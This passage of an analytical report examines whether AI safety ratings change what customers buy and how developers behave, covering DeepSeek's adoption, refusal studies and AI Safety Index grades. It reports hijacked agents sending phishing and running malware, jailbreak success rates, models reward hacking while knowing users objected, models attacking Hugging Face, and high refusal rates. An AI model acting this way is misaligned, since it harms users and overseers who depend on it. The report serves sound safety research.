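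BitSight and Forrester surveyed more than 200 security leaders in the United States and Britain in 2019. About 40% of companies had lost business because of their security performance, according to Urrico's *Nearly 40% of Enterprises Lose Business Due to Cybersecurity Performance* (CU Times, 2019). A past breach or a badly answered questionnaire could have caused these losses as easily as a low rating. Urrico also writes that 45% of respondents used cybersecurity ratings and that 43% of those, or only about 19% of everyone surveyed, reported them to customers and partners.

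The security company CybSafe similarly found that small suppliers were losing valuable deals because of weak security, according to BetaNews' *SMEs forced to meet cybersecurity demands in order to win contracts*. That finding also concerns security in general, and CybSafe stood to benefit from it.

The closest study of real purchasing decisions, *Vendor selection in the wake of data breaches*, uses 12 years of data from American hospitals to examine how breaches affect their choice of medical-records software. But a breach is much more noticeable than a change in a rating, so hospitals could respond strongly to breaches and still ignore ratings.

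Researchers could test the effect of scores where buyers set a minimum score. If a bank requires 700, a bidder with 705 qualifies and one with 695 doesn't, though the two are probably about equally secure. If bidders just above the line won many more contracts than those just below it, the score would be the likely reason. Reuter and Zitzewitz used the same approach with Morningstar's star ratings. But researchers would need records of losing bids, which private companies have little reason to release.

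The scores may also be losing influence. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) predicts that buyers will value the scores less than information that helps them fix weaknesses.

### Setting a minimum or ranking the bidders

A score's effect on a contract depends heavily on how the buyer uses it. In an invented example, three suppliers bid for the same work. The last two columns show the price of each bid after the buyer subtracts a credit for every point above 650.

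| Supplier | Score | Price | Price with a $100 credit per point | Price with a $200 credit per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780 | $110,000 | $97,000 | $84,000 |
| B | 720 | $100,000 | $93,000 | $86,000 |
| C | 650 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

A buyer who ignores the scores chooses C, which is cheapest. A buyer who requires a score of at least 700 and then looks only at price chooses B. A buyer who weighs price and score together chooses C if each point is worth $100, but A if each is worth $200. The 700-point minimum gives C a strong reason to gain 50 points, but A gets no benefit from scoring 80 points above it.

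Buyers usually treat security certificates as minimum requirements. Many require suppliers to be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that certification is pass or fail. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has low, moderate and high levels, based on how much damage a breach could do. An agency that needs the moderate level can exclude services that lack it, then compare the rest on price and features.

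FedRAMP affects which companies can sell to the government because federal policy directs agencies to use authorised services, whether or not their officials care about security. Managers at a private company can more easily waive its minimum score if they badly want a particular product.

### Safety scores for businesses choosing AI models

In June 2025, Microsoft added a safety ranking to the catalogue where businesses choose AI models on Azure, its cloud platform. The ranking is based on how often attempts to elicit harmful content succeed. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025), who works at Microsoft, writes that customers can use an accompanying chart to find the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a minimum safety level. Liu acknowledges that no single benchmark covers every aspect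 of safety.

A hurried customer could misread some of the related rankings. On one, a higher score means a model is better at detecting toxic content, while on another it means the model knows more about dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical weapons.

Before Microsoft launched its safety leaderboard, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, citing the Financial Times, said the leaderboard was expected to influence which models customers chose. Microsoft does not seem to have published data showing that it did, and its documentation still describes the leaderboards as a preview. Microsoft could test their effect by hiding the safety scores from a random half of customers and comparing which models the two groups used. But it also sells the models it ranks, including OpenAI's, so it might be reluctant to publish a result that embarrassed a partner.

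*RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes how a security team might use one of its report cards when a developer wants to put a new model in a customer-facing chatbot. The team checks whether the model meets minimum standards for reliability and privacy. It might then require extra monitoring if the transparency score is low, or stricter checks on user input if attackers can easily manipulate the model. A poor score could therefore make the chatbot safer without changing which model the company buys, and sales figures would not show this benefit.

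Sima also recommends the report cards as evidence for auditors, though a company could use that evidence to justify a model it had already chosen. Neither he nor Reavis gives figures on how often a grade led a company to choose a different model.

An audit by the compliance firm Holistic AI shows that a buyer needs more evidence to rank good models than to exclude bad ones. Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 blocked all 37 attempts to bypass their safeguards, while DeepSeek R1 blocked 12 and Grok-3 blocked one. Almost any minimum score would have admitted Claude and o1 and excluded the other two. To choose between Claude and o1, a buyer would have had to rely on another 200 prompts, on which o1 gave about four unsafe answers (2%) and Claude gave none. Even the perfect scores are limited evidence,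 because a model that fails to block 5% of such attempts would have about a 15% chance of blocking all 37 (0.95^37 ≈ 0.15).

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published a list of AI risks for businesses, developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Companies could use the list to develop a common set of questions for suppliers, which would make the answers easier to compare, though they couldn't choose a model from the list alone.

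The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched with the list does not yet score data privacy or malicious use of the software tools a model can operate, though a business might well pay to avoid both risks. The list and the index are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on purchases.

### Government purchasing rules for AI

Some governments require evidence about an AI system's safety before they use it. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI for federal agencies. Neither covers national security systems. One gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that help make decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and keep monitoring them. If a system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it or get a waiver.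 The other memo sets rules for buying AI, including contract terms that let agencies monitor a system's performance and risks.

A third memo, from December 2025, tells agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a model card, the developer's description of a model and its test results. The memo is mainly about truthfulness and political neutrality, so a supplier could satisfy it without showing that its model resists misuse.

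None of these memos requires a minimum grade on a published safety rating. An agency could use a rating to narrow its choices, but it would still have to test a high-impact system for the agency's intended use. There is no good evidence yet that the rules have changed which developers win federal contracts.

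## AI adoption records of DeepSeek R1 and other systems

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is probably the best-known example of an AI company that kept gaining users despite published evidence of poor safety and security. Its app topped the American App Store in January 2025. In October 2026, one of its models was the most used on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. The order of events and the models' other attractions make it unclear whether this record shows that customers don't care about AI safety.

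### DeepSeek's first weeks

DeepSeek released its phone app on 10 January 2025 and its R1 model on 20 January. R1 seemed to match o1, OpenAI's latest model at the time, according to RetailWire's *DeepSeek AI Surpasses ChatGPT in App Store* (2025). R1 was also open-weight, so other companies could run it themselves.

Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* estimated that people had downloaded DeepSeek's app more than a million times in its first two weeks, when Grok's app had yet to reach 500,000. On 27 January, DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the American App Store (Dawn, *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store*, 2025). News coverage of its success then reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen 17% (Economy Middle East) and that President Trump had called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies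 (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025).

The first widely reported safety and security problems came on 29 January, two days after the app reached the top. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela had got DeepSeek to produce instructions for making bombs and untraceable toxins, and the cloud-security company Wiz announced that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases. Wiz says the database held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories and secret keys, and that DeepSeek promptly secured it. *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (OECD, 2025) reports that the exposure led to inquiries from Italian and Australian regulators.

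The first rush of downloads therefore can't show that customers knew about these problems and ignored them. A fall in use after a government ban wouldn't show that customers had responded to the findings either, because a ban takes the choice away from them.

### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was close to a safety rating because CAISI gave rival products the same tests.

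DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of doing the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

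A self-interested buyer has much more reason to worry about hijacking than about a model complying with strangers' malicious requests. If customers had responded only to the hijacking result, businesses running agents should have moved away from DeepSeek more than people using it to answer questions did. CAISI's adoption figures don't separate the two groups.

Some customers may also have distrusted the evaluation because it came from the US government, which has an interest in promoting American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably have wondered how much the evaluation served trade policy, even if the tests were sound.

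CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the increase as more than 1,000%. It adds that V3.1, the newest of the three models, received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks. That was about 25% more than the first-month total for the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison.

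Nearly all of this growth came after the Kela and Wiz findings, so they did not stop people from adopting DeepSeek. But the growth came before CAISI's own results, and an eight-month total doesn't show whether downloads slowed after any particular report.

### DeepSeek's growth in 2026

DeepSeek's later growth is more relevant because the CAISI results were public by then. On OpenRouter, its V4.1 Flash model processed 41 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) between 5 and 11 October 2026. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives totals for that week of 19 trillion tokens for American models and 87 trillion for Chinese ones. About 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens are unattributed, so the comparison between countries is rough. DeepSeek was still first two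 weeks later, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

DeepSeek also launched Harness, an application for running AI agents, in August 2026. The company says Harness grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million on 4 November (*DeepSeek's AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*, The Business Times). Nobody outside the company seems to have checked these figures. If they are right, many people were using DeepSeek's software for agent work, where hijacking is most dangerous, a year after CAISI had warned about that risk.

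However, tokens are a poor guide to the number of customers. The average Harness user consumed about 60 million tokens a day, as many as 3,000 chatbot users consuming 20,000 each. At that rate, about 98,000 people could account for all 41 trillion tokens that put V4.1 Flash at the top of OpenRouter's list. OpenRouter is also only a small part of the market. At its November rate, Harness alone would use about 644 trillion tokens a week, nearly four times as many as all the models on OpenRouter processed in the October week.

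The 2025 test results may also not apply to the models people were using by then. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026, but it covered capability and cost and reported no security tests. Customers could see DeepSeek's F in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, though that grade is for the company's conduct.

### Price, capability and open weights

DeepSeek's models had several attractions that could outweigh a bad safety record. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, explains that users liked R1 and V3 because the models were free to use and adapt, cheap to deploy and good enough for many purposes. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that a second-best model can spread widely if it is cheap and open, especially in poorer countries. Customers there may not be considering the best American model.

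Open models from other Chinese companies were also widely downloaded. In 2025, China supplied over 44% of downloads of popular new open models, compared with about 28% for the United States, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Several companies contributed to this share, so it is probably due partly to what their models have in common and not to anything specific to DeepSeek.

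Price does not straightforwardly explain DeepSeek's adoption. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance. DeepSeek could still have seemed cheaper, because developers advertise a price per token and some models need more tokens to finish a task. A model priced at $1 per million tokens costs $3 for a task if it needs three million tokens, while a model priced at $2 per million costs $2 if it needs one million.

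By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It was about eight months behind the best American models on CAISI's tests, but DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with models released only two months earlier. Customers who believed DeepSeek's figures would have thought they were giving up very little capability for the lower price.

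Low cost and openness don't guarantee wide adoption, though. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Yet CAISI reported that, a month after release, Kimi had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age. One likely reason is that R1 got far more publicity. Safety findings are unlikely to explain the difference, because R1 got worse publicity about safety than Kimi did.

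In the same figures, Kimi's downloads were also less than 5% of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss in its first month, so gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. People who wanted an open model did not always choose a Chinese one.

### Who saw the findings

Many of DeepSeek's users may never have heard about the test failures. The data firm Sensor Tower, in early estimates reported by Economy Middle East, put 23% of the app's downloads in China, 15% in the United States and 6% in Egypt. More than half were in other countries, where an American government press release or a security company's blog post may have had little coverage.

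A survey could test this explanation by asking DeepSeek users whether they knew about the safety results before they started using it, then telling a random half of those who didn't. If the informed half used DeepSeek less over the following months, lack of awareness would explain part of its growth. If both halves used it equally, better publicity for safety ratings would probably have made little difference.

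### Running the model on other servers

A company that worries about DeepSeek's handling of data can use its models without sending DeepSeek anything. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) notes that cloud providers offer standard open models such as DeepSeek's from their own machines. A large company can also run the models on its own machines. Using the models this way is a sensible response to the exposed database, so their growing use doesn't prove that customers ignored the breach.

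It does much less about the other findings, because the company is still running the same model.

| Published problem | Does moving the model to other servers solve it? | What else a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed chat records | Yes, as far as DeepSeek's servers are concerned | Secure the new servers |
| Agents that obey an attacker | No | Limit what agents can reach and require approval for risky actions |
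| Compliance with malicious requests | No | Add a separate safety filter |
| Misleading political claims | No | Check answers on sensitive subjects |

Customers who took the precautions in the last column would have responded to the safety findings without buying a different system, so model usage figures would not show their response.

Moving to other servers can't explain all of DeepSeek's growth either. The company counts Harness users by their connections to its own servers, so those 1.54 million people had not protected their data by moving to other servers.

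### The missing comparison

DeepSeek's growth shows that bad safety findings didn't prevent a popular and inexpensive model from spreading. The findings may still have slowed its growth, but nobody knows how many people would have used DeepSeek without them. If downloads would otherwise have grown 14-fold by September 2025, for example, the findings reduced them by about a fifth, to the published figure of about 11-fold (11/14 ≈ 0.79).

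To estimate the effect, a researcher would need daily usage data by country or customer type, and some reason why one group learned about the findings before another. For example, they could compare countries where newspapers covered the CAISI results prominently with similar countries where a bigger story displaced them. CAISI's single growth figure doesn't allow such a comparison.

### Votes against refusals

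The DeepSeek case is about whether customers avoid unsafe models. There is better evidence that some users dislike refusals, which are one kind of safety behaviour.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the one they prefer. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to distinguish ethical refusals, where a model declines a request as harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or information to help.

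| Type of answer | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even normal answers won less than half the time because voters could also declare a tie. Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones, although both left the user without an answer. Pasch suggests that people feel judged when a model calls their request inappropriate. Voters penalized refusals less when the request clearly involved something sensitive, such as illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

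These votes are real choices, but they are free and don't commit anyone to a product. The voters were also using a website for testing models, and some were probably trying to see what the models would refuse. Models also refuse harmless requests, so people who vote against a refusal don't necessarily prefer dangerous answers.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same website to estimate how refusals affect competition between developers. The paper finds that proprietary models give better answers overall but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain market share. A developer that tightens its safeguards alone may therefore lose some users to a worse product, but would lose fewer if its rivals had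 to do the same.

### What people do after a refusal

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) looked at users' behaviour instead of their votes. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment. He selected the riskier prompts from records of real conversations with 15 models and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

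The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a collection of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest fall for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated fall was 0.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 0.7 points.

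Refusals would have a much smaller effect on a product as a whole, because most conversations don't contain one. If a model refused in 2% of conversations and each refusal cut the share of users continuing by 17.4 points, the overall share would fall by about 0.35 points. The study also doesn't track users after the conversation ends, so it can't show whether those who gave up on a request came back later. Users who keep trying to get past a refusal count as engaged, though they may be about to cancel.

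The method assumes that chance decides which of two similar prompts the model refuses. A small difference in wording could affect both the model's answer and the user's persistence, for example if people determined to bypass the safeguards phrase their requests in a particular way. Kireyev tests how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn each result, but he can't rule one out.

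Developers can reduce users' dissatisfaction with refusals by explaining them. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. People were still more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. They may not have noticed that the answers were wrong, in which case a model that refuses when it doesn't have the answer would be at a disadvantage to one that misleads its users.

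Another user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found that users reacted most negatively to outright refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded also affected people's views of what was ethically appropriate far more than the user's intended use of the answer did. A model that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest could therefore be about as safe as one that refuses completely, and lose fewer users.

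Users notice every refusal they get but don't see the attacks by other people that the same safeguards prevent, and this imbalance underlies all these results. A developer whose system refuses more requests immediately dissatisfies some users, and a safety rating would have to attract enough other customers to make up for them.

### Downloads of models without refusals

Some people use open-weight models modified to remove refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

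*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so a small number of popular ones accounted for most of the total.

Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new cloud computer each day may download it each time. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one modified model among the 529 available on OpenRouter in October 2025. Perhaps few developers who buy access through that platform want modified models, or perhaps the companies that host models don't want to offer them.

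The number of models is even weaker evidence of demand, because it partly reflects how easy they are to make. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that new original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025. It also counts 8,164 repackaged copies of 3,471 originals, so a simple total would count many models more than once.

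Software built on these models is a better sign that people want to use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, and the rest could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. At least one company sells access to such models alongside mainstream ones, so some customers are apparently willing to pay for them.

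WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, mentions cybersecurity research, police simulations of terrorist attacks, pornography and scams as reasons for wanting models that don't refuse requests. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objects to a small group of companies deciding what is acceptable. Someone who shares that view might avoid a model with a high safety rating on principle, even if they never planned to use it for anything harmful.

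### Scandals, politics and ratings

Customers who leave an AI company after a scandal may be responding to safety concerns, but not necessarily to a safety rating. News of a scandal is more likely than a rating to change what people do because it reaches people who weren't looking for safety information, describes a particular harm, and often gives them someone to be angry with.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which led to a ban on its products, shows how hard it is to separate customers' motives. If people subscribed to Claude because of the dispute, some might have concluded that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, others might have opposed the government or military uses of AI, and others might have just heard of Claude for the first time. Only the first group would have chosen Claude because they thought it was safer, and even they might not have known Anthropic's grade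 in any safety index.

App-store rankings after such an event would not prove that customers had switched systems. A ranking compares an app's recent downloads with those of other apps, so curiosity can raise it for a few days. Cancellations would be better evidence of switching, particularly if the same people then paid for a rival. The most useful figure would be how many of the new subscribers were still paying six months later.

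Adoption figures are also hard to interpret after a scandal over what a chatbot will produce, because the same news can attract some people and repel others. If a service with 10 million users lost 1 million after a scandal and gained 1.2 million who wanted fewer restrictions, its total would rise by 2%, and a reader who saw only the total would think nobody cared. This could easily apply to Grok, since one of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed avoided it after reading about its use of personal data, while other users may choose it because they expect fewer refusals.

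Revenue is similarly hard to interpret at a fast-growing company such as OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If a company's revenue was growing by 6% a month and an incident cost it 4% of its sales, it would still report growth of about 1.8% that month (1.06 × 0.96 ≈ 1.018). Business customers on annual contracts might also wait until renewal to leave. Higher revenue after the breach would therefore be weak evidence that customers had forgiven OpenAI, and revenue estimates from unnamed sources would be weaker still. Even a clear fall in revenue could have another cause, such as a rival's price cut or a delayed product.

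A cleaner test would compare usage before and after a rating is published. OpenRouter publishes weekly usage for individual models, and Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan both launched their ratings on 1 December 2026. A researcher could pair models that had similar prices and capabilities before that date and check whether the better-rated model in each pair gained use afterwards. Because both ratings launched on the same day, this would measure their combined effect. The comparison would also need to exclude any model whose developer was in the news that month or whose price had changed.

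## How AI developers respond to being rated

AI companies usually see their own safety ratings, even though customers may never see them, so a rating could make AI safer without changing what customers buy. Chile's warning labels similarly led cereal makers to change their recipes. The AI Safety Index is a good way to check this because the Future of Life Institute has graded the same six companies in all four editions.

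### Scores across four editions

The table gives each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a D is worth 1.0.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
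| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The average score rose by half a point in the first year and then fell slightly. OpenAI improved most, by almost a whole letter grade. It had declined to take part in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). That edition lowered a company's transparency grade by one step (such as from a C to a C-) for not engaging with the survey. Transparency was one of six domains, so the penalty could lower the overall score by only about 0.06 points (0.33/6).

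Changes in method probably explain more of the rise. The largest increase in the average came between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, dropping some that had little to do with AI safety, such as carbon offsets. The reviewers also changed, and only four have served on all four panels.

The two latest editions are easier to compare because the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. Small changes in grades still mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could cause that drop by grading OpenAI one letter lower (1 ÷ 5 reviewers ÷ 6 domains ≈ 0.03). The new grade appears as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

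DeepSeek, which joined the index in July 2025, had much larger swings. Its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months, then fell to 0.47. Its safety practices probably didn't change that much. The December 2025 panel had new members and background material on Chinese regulation, which might explain the rise. The next panel had similar material, though, so the material doesn't explain the fall.

The drop in xAI's score looks more like a real change. The company had answered every earlier survey but did not answer the latest one, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI had received a D and a list of suggested improvements in December 2025, but these evidently did not lead it to do better.

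### Changes the institute recommended

The institute publishes recommendations for each company, so researchers can check which ones they followed. The clearest case is whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report safety problems. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by December Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon and Google DeepMind had shared details of its own policy. By June 2026, Anthropic had published its policy, but the other three had not.

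Max Tegmark, the institute's president, believes companies have begun to take the index more seriously, with Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of their progress (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he says the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions". But his organisation publishes the index, and no company seems to have said publicly that it changed a policy because of its grade.

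Companies had reasons besides the ratings to publish more. OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed how severely it restricted criticism of the company. California passed a law in 2025 that requires leading developers to disclose safety information. The institute itself links newer safety documents to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

A published policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment of whistleblowers. In the July 2026 review, even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of the process for handling reports, such as investigation standards. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

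Meta did follow some of the institute's other advice. In December 2025, the institute recommended that Meta test its models more thoroughly and answer the survey. Six months later, Meta had done both, and its score had risen from 1.10 to 1.32. Meta may have planned the extra testing anyway, but it could answer the survey only because the index existed. The survey gives the public useful information, as Cumming (2025) points out in the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Answering it also counts towards a company's grade, but doesn't make a model safer.

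Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose about their models, so a company can improve its score by publishing more about a model it hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute used the index's May 2024 edition as one of its own indicators that year but later dropped it.

Raters who want companies to keep improving also have to keep checking. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch tracked what leading developers were doing to prevent catastrophes, but as of July 2026 he had not updated it since September 2025. A company gains little by improving for a rater who may not check again. The site might still have some indirect influence, because the Future of Life Institute uses the site's list of safety research when grading companies.

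### Weaker pledges to pause

The four companies with the highest grades all weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also backed away from its pause commitments.

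These changes did not necessarily lower the companies' grades for safety frameworks. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, while OpenAI's stayed at C+. Only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers criticised the weaker pledges but gave credit for detail elsewhere, such as Anthropic's definitions of risk levels and outside reviews.

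There is a reasonable case for making a pause conditional, because if only the most careful developer stops, a less careful one may take the lead. But if every company waits for its rivals, nobody has to stop first, and the reviewers thought such conditions encouraged a race to the bottom. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify.

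### The hope of a race to the top

Zico Kolter of Gray Swan hopes that ratings will start a "race to the top", and Anthropic has used the same phrase for its hope that rivals will copy its safety practices. This can work only if being safer brings a company something its rivals also want, such as customers, recruits or a better reputation.

In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. By December 2025, Meta and xAI had too. Concern for their reputations may have contributed, but all five companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such frameworks.

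Independent reviews of incidents may be spreading too. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* describes Anthropic's plan to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate its incidents from inside the company. METR had already investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

More expensive practices have spread less. In July 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risks. Such trials can measure how much a model helps someone cause harm. A year later, reviewers found that no company, including Anthropic, had run them on the flagship models in the index.

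Competition can also leave less time for testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now have far less time to study a model before its release. Tegmark similarly says that companies rush to launch before their competitors. Ratings would counter this pressure only if developers valued a good grade more than an earlier launch, and so far there is little sign that they do.

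### Whether a better score means a safer system

A company could respond to a rating by improving its score without making its models safer. This is especially easy with grades for company conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes such grades as more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. A company's grade for its practices can differ from its grade in a domain that includes tests of its models. In July 2026, Z.ai got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, which includes such tests, while Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and a D- for current harms.

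Behaviour scores can also differ because the tests measure different weaknesses. Indirect prompt injection needs an attacker, while reward hacking comes from the model, so a model could be good at spotting hidden instructions and still cheat on tasks from its own user. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that cheated showed, when asked, that they knew users didn't want this.

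Google had the best result on prompt injection and the worst on reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker, but these results came from different models, so they don't prove that the two abilities conflict. According to *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's models did well on both tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and the Claude models came just behind Google's best on prompt injection.

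The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If each counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as those two Claude models. A model that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score, but a buyer might need very different precautions for each kind of cheating.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated requests about terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more vulnerable to some attacks on their safeguards. In a test for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

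Anthropic got a better grade than OpenAI in the July 2025 index, but an OpenAI model came out ahead in Anthropic's own tests. Both companies warned that their tests were artificial, and Anthropic thought its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. Anthropic (2025) called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature".

When ratings agree, they may be relying on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute's index uses safety tests from Stanford and other researchers, and its first two editions also used results from Gray Swan's testing platform. A buyer who saw a company do well in both the index and a Gray Swan ranking in 2025 might have counted the same evidence twice.

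A low attack success rate can also make a model sound safer than it is. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 2.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977^100 ≈ 0.90). In practice, attackers can also learn from their failures. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with a fixed set of attacks therefore create a false sense of security. He works for Gray Swan, which runs competitions where people invent new attacks. In one competition, which the company described in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

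Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote the research paper on such a competition, included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as Gray Swan. This cooperation could help developers fix weaknesses quickly. It also means that some companies work with their rater in a way that others don't, so Gray Swan should disclose which developers see its attacks before it tests their models.

### Models that recognise tests

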